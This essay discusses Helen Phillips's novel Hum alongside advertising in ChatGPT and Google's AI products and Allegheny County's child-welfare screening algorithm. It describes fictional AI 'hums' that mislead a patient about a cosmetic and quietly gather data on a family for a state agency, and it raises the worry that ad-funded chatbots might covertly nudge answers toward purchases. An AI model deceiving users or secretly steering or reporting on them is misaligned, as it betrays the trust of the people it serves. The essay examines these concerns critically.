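The price of avoiding ads in ChatGPT is hard to work out. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion in late August, when ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. That is less than a dollar per user per year, though the average includes subscribers who see no ads and people in countries the ads had not yet reached. The Go plan costs $8 a month in the United States, or $96 a year, and still has ads, so people on the higher plans are paying mainly for other things. The free opt-out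 is closer to the bargain in *Hum*, except that users accept fewer messages instead of paying money.

The formats are becoming more conversational. In September, OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents. *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* (Barry Schwartz, 2026) describes them as chatbots that a business sponsors and that users can talk to after clicking an ad. The conversation is labeled and separate from the original one. A sponsored agent openly works for the advertiser, like a shop assistant, which makes it more honest than a hum. It may still benefit from trust that ChatGPT has earned by helping with other things, as the cream benefited from the operation. *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) reports that in October the company was also testing ads that appear while ChatGPT works on a reply.

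Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a language model interprets what the user wants over several turns of a chat and runs an auction among advertisers. This needn't affect the answers, but users can't confirm that it doesn't, because the label they see doesn't show whether a company that earns money from shopping has made its chatbot slightly more likely to talk about shopping. Outsiders could test whether ads affect the answers by putting the same questions to accounts with and without ads and counting how often each brand comes up.

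Google shows ads in AI Mode, the chatbot version of its search engine. Sood (2026) reports in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* that Google extended them to ten more countries in October, including India and Canada, and began showing them after follow-up questions in the United States. Google promises to mark the ads as sponsored. Queries in AI Mode are three times as long as ordinary searches, so people reveal more about what they want. Google says people click on these ads about as often as on its regular product results.

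Google's main assistant, the Gemini app, may be next. In December, *Google planea anuncios en Gemini con datos de chats* (Dergarabedian, 2026) described a job posting from Google DeepMind for an engineering director to build advertising into the app. The director would need to recognize commercial intent over several turns of a conversation. When the Bureau of Investigative Journalism asked about the posting, Google changed the job title but not the duties. The posting is a fairly clear sign of what Google has in mind, though it isn't a launch.

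### Whether people notice

OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users seldom dismissed them. This is mildly reassuring, but users may also have left some ads open because they didn't notice them.

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested this in *GenAI Advertising*, with a chatbot that worked personalized product recommendations into its answers. They divided 179 people among three versions, with no ads, unlabeled ads or labeled ads. Participants had trouble detecting the ads and rated the answers with unlabeled ads more highly. Once they knew about the ads, they found them manipulative and intrusive and trusted the chatbot less.

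With 179 people in three groups, the experiment is too small to measure modest differences well. It also tested ads inside the answers, which OpenAI's rules forbid, so it can't show that people overlook ads in a separate, labeled box. It is better evidence about the rosehip cream, because the participants' ratings suggest that May was not unusually careless to miss the switch after hours of excellent care.

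The participants who wanted to change their ad settings tended to ask the chatbot instead of clicking the disclosure. May likewise tells the hum to stop. It drops the bird statistics at once, but she has to refuse the cream, the lotion and the boots one at a time.

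## The missing children and the hum in the apartment

After the operation on her face, May tries to keep her family away from devices for three nights. She uses the money she was paid for it to buy four tickets to the Botanical Garden, and insists that everyone leave their phones and bunnies at home. She nearly loses the children twice, first when they wander off and again when a government agency considers taking them away.

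### Bunnies and wooms

Lu, eight, and Sy, six, use their bunnies for school, messages and entertainment. The Los Angeles Times says that going without one is forbidden because parents and local authorities use the bunnies to monitor children's whereabouts and health. The Webbs are short of money but can have such gadgets because advertisers subsidize them. In Nautilus' *The Dark Underbelly of the Near Future* (2024), Phillips explains that the Webbs give their attention in exchange, while the things they need, such as rent and access to nature, are expensive.

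Each of the four family members also has a woom, a pod that can imitate a womb with reddish light and the sound of a heartbeat. At night they retreat into separate pods.

May resents the devices but uses them to watch her family. She tracks their locations, and when she wants to know what Jem is thinking, she climbs into his woom and reads his search history. When ElGenaidi asked about this, Phillips said people's complicity in their own surveillance was the question of the whole book. Phillips doesn't blame people for it, since neither governments nor companies protect them.

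On the evening May announces the trip, she finds a gaunt, red-eyed monster on the screen of six-year-old Sy's bunny, and the power button won't turn it off. According to SuperSummary, she panics, rips the bunnies off both children's wrists and hides them. Her reaction is understandable, but the way she does it upsets Sy, who is still asking about it at the Garden. Jem argues for keeping the devices but loses, and he secretly packs his phone.

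### The Garden and the open door

May signs a long waiver at the gate without reading it. The cottage where the family stays has its own fruit tree and fountain. Lu has never eaten anything off a plant, and when Sy tries one of the cherry tomatoes growing there, she warns him that it might be poisonous. When May says the place doesn't feel like an illusion, Jem answers that this makes it a good illusion.

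One evening, music plays in the cottage yard, including a song May has been craving without telling anyone. She credits her husband, Jem, and takes his hand, feeling that he knows her deeply. He tells her it is the Garden's automated playlist. The song may have been selected using data about her, or the match may have been luck, as with the advertisement for Phillips's dishrags.

On the second afternoon, the children play in a pool under a waterfall while their parents fall asleep on a flat rock. When May wakes, she finds the children's shoes at the top of the falls, beside an open utility door. It leads to a concrete hallway with a sign for the Third Avenue dumpster. Jem now admits he brought a phone, but it is back at the cottage.

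May asks a hum in the hallway for help, and it plays surveillance footage on its torso. The Garden has recorded the whole stay, as the waiver allowed. The footage includes the children in the bath and May and Jem in bed, filmed by a camera in the lavender wreath above the headboard. Later footage shows Lu and Sy leaving through the door, going into a 7-Eleven for candy and walking barefoot along a canal. A car nearly hits them. Sy lies on the sidewalk crying, "Why did Mommy rip our wrists?"

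May runs out to search the streets and eventually sees the children walking toward her with another hum. Sy kicks her in the shin and says, "You lost us."

The hum won't hand the children over yet because it can't scan May's altered face. The fingerprint that got her painkillers at the pharmacy isn't enough here, so the hum takes DNA from all three of them. Asking for more proof before releasing two children is sensible, though a human police officer would probably have accepted the kick as proof.

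The operation made it harder for May to prove that the children were hers, but it didn't make them harder to find, since their faces were unchanged.

With the bunnies on, the parents could have located the children as soon as they woke up. But the Garden's cameras had filmed two small children walking through a service door into the city, and apparently nobody acted on the footage until May asked. An alarm on the door would have been more useful.

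### Thirteen million views

The family stays on at the Garden. Back at home, May turns on her phone and finds 4,692 emails, mostly from strangers. Somebody has made a video from the Garden's footage, and it has 13 million views. Jem has known for two days but kept quiet to give her a little more peace.

The video shows May wild-eyed in the hallway with the shoes in her hands, then Sy crying and the car that nearly hit the children, and finally May asleep on the rock. Its title calls her a "neglectful mother with anti-cam face" and makes several accusations.

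| The title's accusation | What happened |
|---|---|
| She was neglectful | She and Jem both fell asleep near the water |
| She violently took away the bunnies | She ripped them off after one showed Sy a monster and wouldn't turn off |
| She abandoned the children | They left while she slept, and she ran after them |
| She did it on a luxury vacation | True, though she had paid the overdue rent first |

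The clips are genuine, and parts of the title are fair. Two young children were in a pool below a twenty-foot waterfall with no adult awake, which is dangerous even if they never leave. But viewers hear Sy's question without the context that explains it, because the monster appeared at home, where the Garden had no cameras. The title also leaves out Jem, who was asleep on the same rock. In a line that Shelf Awareness quotes, May concludes that mothers are "more likely to get blamed for things."

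The operation doesn't protect May from this. Recognition software can't identify her, but people who know her still can, and the Garden presumably has her name on the waiver. The operation even helps her accusers. They don't know that the start-up paid her to have it, so she looks like a mother who went to such lengths to avoid cameras because she had something to hide.

The Bureau of Family Aid then calls May to say it has opened an investigation into "negligent treatment of minors". Such a case can end with the state taking custody of the children. Jem makes matters worse by throwing himself in front of a hum in a pet store, hoping to pass it off as an accident and collect insurance. The insurer refuses the claim within minutes, and both parents now look reckless.

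The footage that showed May where her children had gone is now used against her. If she had left the bunnies on, the children would have been much easier to find, and her accusers would have had less to say. The bunny therefore protects the parents' reputation as well as the child. In a city where good parents monitor their children constantly, a mother who stops for three days looks suspicious even if nothing goes wrong.

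Phillips recommended Jessamine Chan's *The School for Good Mothers* (2022) when she talked to Schwartz. Chan's novel is also about a mother who makes one mistake. Frida Liu leaves her toddler alone for about two hours, and the state sends her to an institution where mothers practice parenting on robot children that record how well they do. Her year of being measured gives the state more evidence against her, and she loses custody of her daughter. May keeps her children, largely because of a hum.

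### A guest who doesn't eat

According to the Los Angeles Times, the hum that visits the Webbs' apartment has come to May's rescue. May invites it to dinner. The children lead it to the head of the small table, and Lu announces that they need five place mats. The hum explains that it doesn't eat, then adds, "But if you want, I can pretend to eat."

The visitor tells Lu, who is eight, exactly what would be pretend and lets her decide whether she wants it. It is considerate, and more honest than the hum in the operating room, which let May think for a moment that a cosmetic was a prescription. Children Lu's age still give tea parties for dolls, and adult guests also pretend a little when they praise a dish they don't like.

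But a hum at the head of the table can also see whether there is enough food, whether the children are afraid of their parents, and how May and Jem speak to each other. The hum later uses everything it has gathered about May, presumably including the dinner, in an assessment that goes to the Bureau. A human caseworker who stayed to eat would also be assessing the family, but the family would probably find that easier to remember. The Los Angeles Times notes that the Webbs seem to forget their guest isn't human, and they could just as easily forget that it may be reporting on them.

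So the hum acts as if it cares about the family, and it is almost certainly measuring them at the same time. It is impossible to tell from the dinner whether it really cares, because it would be nice to the children whether it cared about them or just wanted them to behave naturally.

The extent of the hum's authority is less clear. According to Publishers Weekly, May could lose her children if the hums find her guilty of negligence, and Ciabattari likewise says they make decisions about her competence as a mother. In SuperSummary's account, the investigation belongs to the Bureau, and the hum submits material to it. The difference may matter little in practice if the Bureau accepts whatever the hum concludes. The visits serve the investigation, even if they also have other purposes, and May can hardly refuse to let the hum in.

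### Possible futures

When the hum comes back, Lu and Sy have built a fort from every sheet and cushion in the apartment. The whole family crawls inside. A campfire appears on the hum's torso, and the sound of slow breathing fills the fort as a heartbeat fills a woom, but this time the four of them are together.

The hum then shows them what it calls "possible futures". A grown-up Sy walks past burnt trees. Lu is a teenager on the subway with blue streaks in her hair. Wind turbines stand on top of skyscrapers, and a tornado lifts a car.

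The possible futures the hum shows are nearly worthless as forecasts. The hum gives no probabilities, and a possible future can't turn out to be wrong. It is a safe guess that some teenager will have blue hair and that some car will be caught in a tornado. The hum presumably has enough data on the children to show what they might look like when they are older, but it can't predict from that what will happen to them.

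The pictures are better as comfort. May worries constantly about what the planet will be like when her children are her age, and the pictures show her Sy as an adult. The trees behind him are burnt, so the hum isn't lying to her about the climate, but he is alive and walking. A doctor who knew how to talk to a frightened patient might choose a similar mixture of bad news and reassurance. The hum is using its measurements to care for May, or to do something that looks very like caring, and it appears to have thought about what she in particular needs to see.

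### The portrait and the last line

The hum has also put together a portrait of May from all the data on her. It calls the portrait "an empathy machine" and has already submitted it to the Bureau. Then it tells her she is fine ("Not a fine, May, just fine"), and the investigation is over.

The video and the portrait both come from surveillance, but they lead to opposite judgments. Whoever edited the video picked a few moments that made May look like a monster. The hum used far more material to make something that would let an official feel what it was like to be her. The extra data helped May only because the hum chose to use it sympathetically, and she had no say in how either version presented her. Her defense against surveillance depended on more surveillance, and a mother who had kept the hum out of her apartment might have had nothing to counter the video with.

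After giving May the news, the hum settles among the family and tells them to notice what they have. The campfire and the breathing stop, and the hum's face goes dark. Sy, close to tears, asks whether it is dying, and Lu says no.

The hum is built to sell things, so it has every reason to keep people looking at its screen, but it turns the screen off and tells the family to stop watching and pay attention to one another. This is the best evidence in the novel that a hum might care about someone. Phillips told Nautilus that she would like an AI with "some sense of when to step back and enable humans to connect". She also told Schwartz that hums are designed to cause very little friction, but that the hum changes somewhat in this respect over the course of the book, and its instruction to the family does cause a little friction.

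The epilogue makes this harder to trust. The children urge May to look at the portrait, but she has to leave them and shut herself in her woom to see it. She sits in the dark until she sees the operating room again, with the hum above her, and feels the pain on her skin. The needle that came toward her eye in the novel's opening, when "she tried not to flinch," now comes closer "and she did not flinch."

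A hopeful reader can take this to mean that May is braver, or that the hum has shown her that she is braver than she thought. It could also mean that she has got used to the needle and to machines that know everything about her.

A third possibility is that both sentences describe the same moment accurately, because the first says only that May tried not to flinch. A hum bending over her could see that she held still, but it would have had to guess at the effort, which the final version no longer mentions.

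The Listener's critic, whose review the NZ Herald carries, finds the resolution clunky and only "happy-ish", and thinks it sweeps the awfulness back under the carpet. This is a fair criticism of the plot. The Bureau's decision removes a threat that surveillance had created, but May still has no job, and the money from her face won't last. Phillips told Prospect (2026) that she thinks of a novel as a question rather than an answer. That justifies the novel's last line well, since it stays uncertain after several readings, but it is less convincing as a defense of an investigation that ends because a robot says everything is okay.

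### Kind or smothering

The Los Angeles Times calls the hums the "kindest, sanest creatures" in the novel because they don't suffer the dread that people can't escape. Big Issue's review calls them "worryingly nice but smothering" and describes their constant presence as creepily manipulative.

The two reviewers agree that hums are nice but disagree about how much that niceness is worth. Even if the hums are saner than May, their calm is a poor guide to its worth, because they have much less to fear, with no rent to pay and no children to lose. May screams at Jem in the hallway because her children are missing, and a parent who stayed as calm as a hum at that moment would be alarming.

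Big Issue's word "smothering" describes the situation better than it describes the hum's manners. The hum is tactful at dinner and knows when to stop in the fort, but its presence is smothering because nobody dares to send it home. May has to be hospitable to a machine that could help take her children, and she would have to be even if its affection were real.

David Lewis asks instead what people owe to hums. He describes a scene in which May's automatic taxi runs over a hum to avoid hitting a delivery vehicle. There is no blood, but May sees a body on the pavement and is shaken. The taxi tells her that it swerved to protect her. Lewis thinks the machines define harm too narrowly, as physical injury, when their control of the economy has already crippled people financially and emotionally. The apartment hum does better than the taxi because it attends to the family's feelings, but it too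 fails to repair the larger harm, since it can't give May back the job she lost to the technology inside it.

Greenburger (2024), in *Facing Motherhood in an Unrecognizable World*, quotes a line about elderly people in the novel who chose the company of hums over that of humans at the end of their lives. The line is sad, though their choice may reflect the human company available to them more than the hums themselves.

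When ElGenaidi called the hums eerie and sinister, Phillips replied that she hoped they were also appealing and friendly, and that readers would sometimes feel fond of them or find them wise. She thinks the friendliness is part of the danger, because people would be on their guard against a robot that looked like a warrior but easily let a cute one into their lives. Her example, from Sherry Turkle, is the internet "cookie", a tracking file named after something people have been saying yes to since early childhood.

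She also told Nautilus that people readily attribute empathy to anything that speaks kindly and looks them in the eye. Readers should therefore be cautious about seeing empathy in the dinner scene, where the hum does little else. The hum's going dark in the fort is harder to explain as charm. Phillips told Hicklin, in *Helen Phillips on a mother's primal love*, that paying to stop the ads also makes hums capable of much deeper and wiser conversation. If so, hums' kindness is real but unevenly distributed, and the families most likely to need a sympathetic hum are the least able to afford one.

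### Scoring families in Allegheny County

A real child-welfare agency has been using software to assess families since 2016. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, receives thousands of reports of possible neglect each year and can't investigate them all. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps its staff choose. It works roughly like this:

1. Somebody calls the county's hotline about a child, and a call screener takes down the details.
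2. The tool looks up the family in county records, which cover earlier child-welfare cases, jail, juvenile probation and publicly funded treatment for mental illness or addiction. The first version also used records of welfare benefits.
3. It estimates how likely the county is to remove each child from home within two years, and converts the estimate into a score from 1 to 20. The family gets the score of its highest-scoring child.
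4. The screener and a supervisor decide whether to investigate. For the highest scores, the county investigates unless a supervisor overrules the tool.

The software influences who is investigated, but it doesn't determine whether anyone's children are taken. Investigators and judges make the later decisions without seeing the score. Reports of serious abuse bypass the tool because state law requires the county to investigate them.

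May would probably have received a favorable score. The score is based on a family's past records, not on what the caller reports, so neither the waterfall nor the video would have raised it. The Webbs had a good salary and private insurance until recently, and therapy paid for through private insurance doesn't appear in the county's files. A poorer mother who went to a public clinic for the same treatment would have a record. This supports Mond's complaint that poor families already live with what frightens May.

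The tool's developers put its accuracy at about 0.76 on a common scale, which means that if you pick one child whom the county later removed and one whom it didn't, the first will have the higher score about 76 percent of the time. Chance would give 50 percent. The tool is useful for ranking a long list, but it still makes many mistakes. As an invented example, suppose the county would remove 100 of every 1,000 children reported to it. A tool about this good might mark 250 children as high risk, including 60 of the 100. The other 190 would be false alarms.

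Another problem is that the tool predicts removal, which is a decision by officials and courts. Perfect accuracy would therefore show only that the tool could predict their decisions. If they removed some children unnecessarily, it would learn to predict those removals too. The developers partly answered this objection in a 2020 study in *JAMA Pediatrics*, which found that children with high scores were also more likely to go to the hospital with injuries. The county doesn't direct hospitals, so this is good evidence that the score reflects real danger as well as officials' habits.

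Evaluations of the tool's effect on racial disparity seem to conflict. The county commissioned Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford to evaluate it, and they reported in 2019 that it had modestly improved the choice of families to investigate and reduced the gap between Black and white children in how often the county opened a case. Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues found in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) that the tool acting alone would have investigated Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than that of white children, and that the screeners' actual decisions reduced the gap to 9 points.

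Both findings can be right. The Stanford study compared the county before and after it adopted the tool, and people made the decisions throughout. Cheng and colleagues compared those people with a hypothetical county where the software made the final decision, and the real county objected that it had never used the software that way. Their result is still a strong argument for keeping the screeners, who told the researchers that they considered the whole situation and allowed for factors the tool left out. The hum in *Hum* does something similar for May, which is one reason its portrait is so much more attractive than a number.

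Past problems can also keep affecting a parent's score. Marissa Gerchick and colleagues pointed out in *The Devil Is in the Details* (2023) that some of the tool's inputs record whether a person has ever been in jail or in the county's behavioral health system. A parent who recovered ten years ago can't change those inputs. Parents don't see their scores either, while May sees her portrait, though only after the case is closed.

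In January 2023, the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department's civil rights division was examining whether the tool discriminated against families with disabilities, since it used records of mental health treatment. The county defended the tool and kept using it. Oregon had dropped a similar tool in 2022.
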